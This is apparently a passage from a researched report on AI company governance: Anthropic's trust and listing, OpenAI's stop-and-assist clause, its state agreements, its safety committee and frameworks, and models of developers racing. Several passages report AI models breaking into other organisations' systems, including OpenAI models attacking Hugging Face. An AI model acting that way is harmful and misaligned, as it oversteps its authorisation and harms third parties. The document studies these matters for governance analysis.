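Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so it is hard to say how secure the trust is. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Anthropic's advisers preferred "failsafe", and said the required majority would grow over time because more powerful technology needed a firmer commitment.

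The size of that majority is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, puts it at 85% of the voting power or, alternatively, 75% of the founders' voting stock, and attributes both thresholds to the certificate of incorporation. loops found no such override in the certificate in force in October 2026 and inferred that it was in the trust agreement. The two sources may have used different versions of the certificate.

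Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust after the listing. Overruling the trust may be one of the limited matters on which employees' Class E shares carry a vote. If he is right, the founders and staff might now be able to do it by themselves, whereas under an 85% rule they would have needed many outside investors to agree.

The stated benefit may be easier to change than the trust. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds of the votes for a PBC to change its stated benefit or give up PBC status. It now requires only board approval and a simple majority, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. The founders have a simple majority of the general vote, but they would still need the board's approval, and if all seven seats were full, at least one of the trust's directors would have to agree. Fried and Reiter's text gives the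 trust no veto of its own under the earlier certificate, but their table comparing Anthropic with OpenAI lists one.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive to push for growth, but a higher share price would still give each founder more money to donate.

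### Pressure from employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their principles, which they call "amoral drift". Suppose a factory keeps its river clean, and a bidder offers its stockholders a high price because he plans to pollute. Each small stockholder knows that one sale will not decide whether the takeover succeeds, so even those who care about the river may take the money. Expecting this, the directors start polluting first, so that no bidder can offer more. The usual remedies take power away from stockholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

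The chapter argues that these companies have guarded against the wrong people. The companies pay scarce engineers partly in shares and buy computing power from technology firms that also invest in them. Such employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want profits as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

Its main example is the attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire Altman in November 2023. The board had no stockholders to please and no duty to make a profit. But employees threatened to resign in large numbers, Microsoft promised them all jobs, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had fired him left. Three months later, OpenAI's staff sold shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

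The chapter presents its account of the employees' motives as speculation. Some may have trusted Altman, or thought that the board had explained itself badly. Whatever the employees' reasons, the board could not make its decision last, even though it had the legal power to remove him. A board that ordered a long pause could meet the same resistance, particularly if rivals were hiring.

Anthropic's listing makes the takeover Hart and Zingales describe very unlikely, because the founders and the trust control the votes. It does less to protect the company from pressure by suppliers. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. According to Zinner, five of the seven sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. The new shares carry no general vote, but the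 suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

Anthropic may hurry because of its spending commitments, even if no supplier asks it to. It has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, almost all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The roughly $117 billion it netted from selling shares would cover the first year. After that, it would need a great deal of revenue or new investment to keep paying for computing during a long pause.

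The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. It also suggests issuing bonds that the company would not have to repay if it met its social goals, which would let it pay suppliers in cash instead of shares. Neither is easy. Share awards of this kind usually pay out after about three years, but a researcher's mistake may take much longer to cause harm. Someone also has to judge whether the company has been safe, and an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy choice, according to the chapter.

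### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that people like Anthropic's trustees may do too little, but they also worry that such people may do too much. They call them "guardians" because they can override the wishes of investors, who did not choose them. Fried and Reiter think guardians can hurt investors and the mission at the same time.

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members and protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. In 2022 Unilever arranged for the Israeli company to keep selling the ice cream permanently,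 although the board had wanted those sales to end.

Fried and Reiter put the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman in the same category. The directors nearly destroyed the company and then lost their seats, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start possible competitors. If Anthropic's trust forced the company to slow down, its engineers might likewise take their work to a rival. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for society, since rivals without guardians would quickly take up whatever those companies abandoned.

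Two episodes are not much evidence, though. The dispute at Ben & Jerry's was about a foreign conflict, not product safety. OpenAI's directors chose the most drastic step available and failed to win the staff's support. Neither board tried anything like delaying one product for three months and explaining why. It isn't clear that a kill switch would have helped at OpenAI, since investors might just have removed the directors a little sooner.

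Supporters of guardians can point to the longer record of companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in parts of Europe. In the research that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews, these companies tend to be profitable and to resist short-term pressure, and they do better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. Anthropic has that separation, since its trustees appoint directors but do not run the business. Fried and Reiter object that the comparison is too favorable. The foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, for instance, needs the company's profits to pay for medical research, so it rarely has a reason to oppose investors. A trust that wanted to slow AI development might have to oppose investors on the company's most valuable decision.

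The best reason to have a trust is that its four directors can vote for a slower pace without losing their seats to investors. If directors at an ordinary company voted to hold back a profitable model, investors could replace them at the next election. Anthropic's investors cannot do that to the trust's directors, and Fried and Reiter themselves doubted that investors would use a kill switch when humanity was actually at risk. But neither the statute nor the trust's purposes require the directors to vote for a slower pace.

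## What has OpenAI promised about competition and safety, and is it binding?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It was worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Neither charity law nor Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations requires such a promise. The promise does not limit how fast OpenAI can race before a suitable rival is close to AGI.

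### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI does not explain whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. Presumably it means the values in its Charter, which include using AGI for the benefit of all and not concentrating power unduly. If stating such values were enough, several rivals would qualify. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" alongside similar statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI also required a legal commitment to the public, Google would not qualify and Anthropic would be the obvious candidate.

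"Safety-conscious" is a lower standard than "safe", because a developer can worry about risks, spend heavily on reducing them, and still have an accident. Not For Private Gain (2026), the critics' September review of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. A stricter word might therefore have excluded every developer. But even under the lower standard, OpenAI could decide that a particular rival isn't careful enough, and it would have a strong commercial reason to think so.

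The rival must also come close to building AGI "before we do". OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters estimate that Anthropic has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has an 80% chance. Anthropic would meet the two-year condition, which depends only on the rival's chances. But OpenAI could reply that the clause doesn't apply because OpenAI is likely to get there first.

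OpenAI may be in roughly this position. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, OpenAI's closest rivals would very probably pass the two-year test, but OpenAI could deny that any of them was ahead. The clause therefore applies most clearly when OpenAI has fallen well behind, and is weakest in a close race, when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

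Even if a rival qualified, OpenAI would have to work out what to do. "Stop competing" might mean cancelling its largest training runs, or giving up on AGI while still selling ChatGPT. "Assisting" could involve lending computers, sending researchers or sharing unpublished work. OpenAI says it will settle such details in case-by-case agreements, which would need the rival's consent and have to comply with antitrust law. The clause is also written for a single leading project. If three developers were equally close, OpenAI would have to choose one to help, and the other two could go on racing.

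OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, because the Charter names no outside judge. Anthropic may well qualify already on a generous reading, but the Charter doesn't require OpenAI to read it that way.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in September 2026, but OpenAI had given little sign of how it regarded the commitment. Its newer statements have a different emphasis. In April Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and argued that no one should have it. OpenAI's new principles did not mention stepping aside for a rival, and Euronews (2026) concluded from this that the company would no longer do so. That conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI left the old promise in place. But OpenAI now has two lists of principles, since in June it named five core principles,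 beginning with "democratization", as the guide to its work when it set out its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026).

Under its Charter, OpenAI would help a rival project reach AGI, perhaps by adding its own computers and staff. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody should have sole control of AGI. Altman could use that idea to argue that a project about to gain such control is not value-aligned, however careful its researchers are.

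At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed another way to restrain developers: limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also write that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress", gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement among AI developers, with safeguards required before each step up.

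A shared limit could work better than the clause because it would also cover developers that OpenAI would never agree to help. But it would require less of OpenAI in the meantime, since it has no effect until other developers accept it. OpenAI could stop competing at any time without anyone's permission.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The Charter gained some legal weight in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it one of their conditions for not opposing the recapitalization. California set out its conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware set out its own in a Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the Delaware statement. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all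 of humanity".

The table lists the California terms that bear most on competition and safety. The verdicts come from Not For Private Gain (September 2026). Lawyers and advocates at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with access only to public information.

| Paragraph | What the memorandum provides | Not For Private Gain's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation | Compliant |
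| 4 | The Group publishes the Charter | Compliant |
| 8 | The Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety practices and has an approval right over the Group's actions on safety and security | Presumed compliant |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release | Compliant |
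| 13 | The Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | Potentially noncompliant |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined |
| 17 | The Group reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | To be determined |
| 19 | The Foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes | Presumed compliant |
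| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes | No verdict |

The verdict on paragraph 8 should be treated with some caution. Not For Private Gain accepts that the rule is in the Group's certificate but doubts that OpenAI follows it, mainly because in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A serious accident may show that a company was careless, but it doesn't show that the directors considered stockholders' returns, which is what the rule forbids.

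Paragraph 3 gives the Group the same mission as the Foundation, so the Group's stated public benefit does not require it to build AGI first either. A director who votes to let a rival build it first has not abandoned the company's purpose, though she may have to explain the loss to stockholders.

The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation. The Group is not a party, even though many of the promises concern its conduct. If the Group broke one, California would probably have to sue the Foundation and argue that it should have used its control over the Group to prevent the breach. The mission-only rule is stronger in this respect because it is also in the Group's own certificate, which binds the Group's directors.

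Paragraph 19 requires OpenAI to give the attorney general advance notice of a change of control, a change to the Group's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special voting rights, or a move out of California. It doesn't require notice before OpenAI doubles its spending on computing or brings a training run forward by six months. But the attorney general can ask about such plans, because senior people from the Group must be available to meet his office every quarter.

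The Foundation's control of OpenAI depends on keeping its special class of shares, and the California Attorney General let the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

### Publishing the Charter and obeying it

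Paragraph 4 of the California memorandum requires the Group to "publish" the Charter. OpenAI could argue that this does not bind it to the Charter's contents, just as a newspaper required to publish a court's judgment does not have to agree with it. The memorandum uses much firmer language elsewhere, for example in requiring the directors to consider only the mission. It also states that it contains all the agreed terms and that no other understandings bind the parties, which would make it harder for California to rely on anything its negotiators intended but did not write down.

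The rest of the paragraph supports the opposite case, stating that the Charter "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". If the Group ignores those principles, that statement is false, and the attorney general agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the understanding that OpenAI's statements were accurate. Delaware's summary is even clearer, listing "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter among the commitments the state secured. Not for Private Gain's November 2025 statement quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", which suggests that OpenAI must do more than keep the Charter on its website.

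The same critics nevertheless thought the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the Group only if it were in the Group's certificate, and it isn't. They are probably right that nobody could enforce it like an ordinary contract. Its wording is too loose for a judge to decide whether a particular rival was value-aligned and close enough to AGI, and then tell OpenAI what help to give.

The attorneys general may be able to enforce a more modest duty. OpenAI agreed that the Group would use the Charter's principles, so it should at least consider them when they apply. If a careful rival announced that it expected to finish AGI within a year, and OpenAI's directors never discussed whether to stop competing, an attorney general could reasonably question whether the Group was using the Charter. If the directors studied the question and honestly decided that the rival did not qualify, a court would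 be much less likely to interfere.

OpenAI might also try to delete the clause. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever text OpenAI puts there later. The first reading makes more sense, since the state would otherwise have bargained for a document that OpenAI could rewrite at any time. But the notice rules don't list changes to the Charter, so an attorney general might learn about one from the website.

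### Is the speed of training a safety and security issue?

The mission-only rule applies to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The memorandum does not define these issues, and Not For Private Gain found no public account of how OpenAI interprets them. This leaves open the important question of whether the rule covers how fast OpenAI trains its models.

Some of the memorandum's wording suggests that they do. Paragraph 9 gives the SSC oversight of safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development includes training. OpenAI put the stop-and-assist clause under the heading "Long-term safety" because it feared a race would leave too little time for precautions. In August 2026, it slowed some of its training for safety reasons after finding that a model called Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Paul Christiano, who joined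 the SSC in September, has warned that rapid AI development could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, as Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports. It would be odd if a committee member could not treat that danger as a safety issue.

OpenAI's investors could answer that almost everything affects speed. The company trains models faster when it raises money, rents a data centre or hires a good engineer. If all such decisions were safety issues, the directors could hardly ever consider stockholders, and their ordinary duty to balance interests would have almost no effect. The attorneys general could have required the directors to put the mission first in every decision, as the critics had asked, but they chose a narrower rule. Paragraph 9 also refers to safety "processes and practices", which sounds more like tests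 and monitoring than the company's timetable. Paragraph 11 lists measures the SSC can require, and the strongest is halting a release, not halting training.

Suppose the Group's directors are deciding whether to start a training run in January or April. The finance department tells them waiting would cost several billion dollars in sales.

If speed is a safety issue, the directors can't weigh that loss as a loss to stockholders. The SSC's approval right would probably also cover the decision, so the committee could insist on April. Minutes showing that the directors chose January to protect the share price would be evidence of a breach.

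The directors could still choose January for the sake of the mission. They might believe that a less careful rival would otherwise reach AGI first, or that OpenAI needs the sales to pay for safety research. Both arguments reintroduce commercial success as a means to the mission, and a court would struggle to tell whether the directors believed them or were using them as an excuse. The rule would remove one motive for racing but leave the mission, the motive OpenAI has always stressed in public.

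If speed is not a safety issue, the directors can give considerable weight to the billions at stake. The SSC could use its clearest power only when the model was finished and ready for release, which is too late for some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped them.

The best reading probably lies between these two. A timetable becomes a safety issue when it takes time away from a particular safeguard, or when the model may be dangerous during training. Larkspur, the invented developer, gave up safety research to start training in January. Under a rule like OpenAI's, its directors should have considered only the mission when making that decision. They could still consider profit when choosing between two data centres, even if one would be ready sooner. This reading keeps the word "development" in paragraph 9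 from being redundant without turning every business decision into a safety issue.

The SSC's approval right is in a contract between the Foundation and the Group, and it has to match the committee's practice before the recapitalization. If the committee reviewed plans for large training runs then, it would have a good claim to review them now. A board resolution from September 2024 also describes the committee's powers. Neither document is public, so the parties may already know more than outsiders about what the committee can review. OpenAI did have to give the contract to California's attorney general.

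The committee might also be able to settle part of the question by acting, because the mission-only rule covers everything its members do in that role. If they asked to see a training schedule and considered whether it was safe, they would have to disregard stockholders' returns in that review.

### The Safety and Security Committee's record

The SSC can halt a release even if the model passes all of OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

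This is the best evidence that the committee does something. Its influence is hard to judge because the public has few details about which models it delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much. A six-month delay that let Anthropic take the lead would test the committee's authority far more than a two-week delay to gather more data.

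In late September 2026 OpenAI called off the release of a new Astra model that, the company said, "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product during a race, but management may have made that decision without the committee.

Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee could oversee a company of OpenAI's size. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that the Foundation employed staff to help them. The Foundation had hired grantmaking staff but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That was a strange thing for the chair of the supervising board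 to say, even though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the committee's role.

The Foundation could address the shortage, because paragraph 13 lets it ask the Group to provide staff and technology at no cost. The Foundation's board decides any disagreement between the two about what is reasonable. If the committee still lacks help, the Foundation's directors share the blame with the Group.

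Most of those directors also sit on the Group's board. When the September review appeared, Kolter was the only one who sat only on the Foundation's board, and the two directors who had joined in July sat on both. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Christiano, who has also been a trustee of Anthropic's trust. He joined the SSC and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from the agreement's first anniversary, dates his appointment to 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

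That met the requirement for a second separate director, though nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. These nine might approve an ambitious timetable as directors of the Group and then have to judge, as directors of the Foundation, whether it was too ambitious. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which may help them notice a conflict, but they will still be reviewing their own decisions.

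*OpenAI Report Card* also describes personal investments that could make the conflict worse. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Shareholders in a chip supplier may gain when OpenAI decides to train more models sooner.

The Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares in the Group if their value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not for Private Gain warned that this would lead the Foundation, and perhaps the SSC, to favour speed. The incentive is real but probably weak for any single model, because a delay of a few months would seldom decide whether the shares reached a target fifteen years away.

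Investors also have a little power over the Group's directors. With two-thirds of the votes, stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. They could use this against directors who seemed too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could disrupt a cautious board more easily than they could make it reckless.

### How OpenAI applied its safety framework

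OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, gave Astra the framework's highest rating, "Critical", for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

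OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated it. The framework dated from April 2025, although OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year. It predated the recapitalization and did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release.

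The timing is the most troubling part. On 18 August OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level. It said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and that it was slowing its training in the meantime. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. On 1 September it confirmed Astra's rating and planned to release the model "soon". The critics complained that OpenAI was inventing safeguards as it needed them, when a framework is meant to set them before anyone is in a hurry.

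OpenAI can fairly say that it slowed down, made some sacrifice to do so, and had new protections in place, including isolated testing environments and more monitoring. Those protections may have been good, but a company that writes its rules after seeing the model can fit them to its schedule, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

The critics found other differences between the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the older document but says only that it "may" seek their input in the newer one. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it has released to others. This is a large gap for a racing developer, which may use its strongest models to build the next ones long before it sells them.

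OpenAI has since done more on outside evaluation than the newer framework requires. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. These organisations may find that a safeguard is weak, but it would be up to the SSC and the attorneys general to determine whether the directors accepted the weakness to please investors.

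### The annual report

Paragraph 17 requires the Group to publish, at least once a year, a report demonstrating its progress toward the mission. Delaware's statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September.

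OpenAI could satisfy the wording of paragraph 17 with a favorable account of its grants and medical research. The critics asked questions that the agreements leave open: what OpenAI counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC had delayed or stopped a model, what staff the committee had, and whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face attack. They also asked whether OpenAI still stood by the stop-and-assist clause and what it had done to prepare for using it.

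A fair test of that promise would be whether OpenAI prepares to keep it. It could do so without slowing any training runs, by naming the people who would decide whether a rival qualified, writing down what evidence they would need, and asking Anthropic or Google DeepMind what kind of help they would accept.

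## Does racing make advanced AI less safe?

OpenAI wrote its stop-and-assist clause because it feared that a race would leave too little time for precautions. Researchers had already modelled such races. Their models are very simple, but they show how developers who all want AI to be safe can each have a reason to skip precautions. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether real developers behave that way.

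### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

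A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with no enmity is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, which matters more if its enmity (how much it dislikes losing to another team) is high. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds risk. Teams stop cutting when the expected benefit of a further cut equals the expected harm from the added risk. Their safety then equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or 1 (total safety) if the result is greater than 1. If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety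 of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when the maximum capability is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

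In the model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the second team no longer gains by chasing it. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, while a leader ahead by 0.6 can choose 0.6.

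There are exceptions. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner will probably be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and to trust each other. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would effectively merge two teams. At full enmity (the first column of the table), going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%, but going from two to one lowers it from 50% to zero.

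Enmity also matters for public-benefit obligations. OpenAI's mission is an outcome that another developer could achieve. If its directors take that seriously, they should have almost no enmity towards a rival that is equally careful and would share the benefits as widely. If every team in the model felt that way, none would reduce its safety precautions at all. A developer that owes its profits to stockholders has more reason to care who wins.

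### When skipping precautions pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Developers earn some money in each round from their existing products, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. In every round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money and take time, or skip them.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has one rival. The prize is worth 10,000 and takes 100 rounds to reach. Customers spend 4 per round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost 1 per round. A developer that skips them moves one and a half times as fast, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys all its winnings. In each round there is also a 50% chance that customers find out and refuse to buy its product. Han and colleagues use these values, among others.

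If both developers take precautions, they share the prize, and each gets 50 per round. Adding 2 from customers and subtracting 1 for precautions gives each developer 51.

If Larkspur alone skips precautions, it finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which works out to 150 per round. It also earns an average of 1.2 per round from customers. Because it has only a 40% chance of keeping its winnings, it can expect 40% of 151.2, or about 60.5 per round. Its careful rival misses the prize and averages 1.8.

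If both skip precautions, they share the prize after 67 rounds, which works out to 75 per round each. Adding 1.5 per round from customers brings each one's total to 76.5, and 40% of that is 30.6.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Larkspur takes precautions** | Larkspur 51, rival 51 | Larkspur 1.8, rival 60.5 |
| **Larkspur skips precautions** | Larkspur 60.5, rival 1.8 | Larkspur 30.6, rival 30.6 |

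Larkspur does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the rival. So both skip them and get 30.6, when they could have had 51 if both had taken precautions. This can happen even if neither is greedy and both understand the danger.

Han and colleagues find that developers in a race take too little care when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers are careful of their own accord.

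Near the top of the range, Larkspur's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to be careful. If the chance of disaster is 70% and the rival is careful, Larkspur gets 51 by being careful too and only about 45 by being careless. But if the rival is careless, Larkspur gets 1.8 by being careful and about 23 by being careless. Larkspur should therefore take precautions only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too.

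When the chance of disaster is below 33%, both developers in the model are better off without precautions, and the researchers warn against regulating them. A public-benefit corporation should be very wary of that conclusion, because the model measures social welfare by what the developers win. In one extension a disaster also hurts the other developers, but the model never counts the public's losses. A 30% chance of disaster might be a good bet for Larkspur but a terrible one for everyone living near it.

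The length of the race matters even more. If the prize is a million rounds away, two careful developers each earn about 1 per round, while a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them earns about 0.5. In that case almost all the money comes from customers, so it is not worth risking for a distant prize. Developers are therefore most tempted to skip precautions when they think the race is nearly over. Altman's forecast for AGI suggests he thinks OpenAI is close to the end.

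With more than two developers, the dangerous range grows because a careless one is more likely to win. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that carelessness spreads less when a few developers have many connections and most have few. A regulator could then influence every developer by focusing on the well-connected ones. But their simulations had at least a hundred developers. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and nearly all of them compete with one another, so the original model probably fits them better.

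### Customers, liability and reputation

Drug companies also gain by being first, but they do not usually race each other to sell untested drugs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who worked at OpenAI at the time, think this is because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argues that the same pressures are weaker in AI.

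Customers can avoid a dangerous product only if they can recognise it, and even the developers find it hard to measure how safe a model is. Many of the people a model might harm are not customers. Liability can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the company owns, so a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over may give it no more reason for caution than one that would bankrupt it once. Regulators need to understand a technology that changes faster than most rules do.

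The Larkspur example shows how little customers might matter near the end of a race. Even if customers always found out when a developer skipped precautions and never bought its products, Larkspur would still get 60 by skipping them while its rival was careful, because nearly all its winnings come from the prize. To make precautions the better choice whatever the rival did, a regulator would have to fine a careless developer about 29 per round, which adds up to almost a fifth of the prize. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's computing bills.

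Askell and colleagues list five things that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety:

- They trust each other to be careful.
- They gain more when everyone is careful.
- They lose less if they are careful and a rival is not.
- They gain less by exploiting a careful rival.
- They lose more when everyone is careless.

Liability and fines mostly affect the last two. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI would help with the second and third, since a developer that came second would no longer lose everything. Outside inspections could build trust. The American nuclear industry has its own inspection body, which people generally consider more successful than a similar scheme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties.

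They also argue that developers can cooperate on safety and still compete. For example, developers could agree never to skip a safety test while still trying to build better models than each other.

Reputation can help in a way the models leave out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that recruits may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Recruits are also more likely to notice a published safety policy than a decision to start a training run three months early.

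### Assumptions that may fail

In both models, safety work slows development. It often does in practice, because people testing one AI system are not building the next. But fixing a coding assistant that deletes its users' files would make it both safer and easier to sell. Accidents can also cause delays, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident. Han and colleagues accept that unsafe behaviour might lengthen the race, but their model leaves out this possibility.

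The advantage of being first may also be smaller than it looks. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that entering late is often better. Developers may also face a long contest to stay slightly ahead rather than a race with a finish line. That would weaken the temptation to risk everything, though developers would still have a reason to hurry if the gap between them was small.

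Finally, the models assume that developers take risks knowingly. A real company may underestimate the danger, and would then be careless even if the race ended. Disagreement about the danger makes things worse. If Larkspur thinks a disaster is likely and its rival doesn't, Larkspur has good reason to expect the rival to skip precautions, and so has less reason to take them itself.

### What safety frameworks say about rivals

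OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause about rivals, and OpenAI wrote in announcing the framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had put a similar provision in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024.

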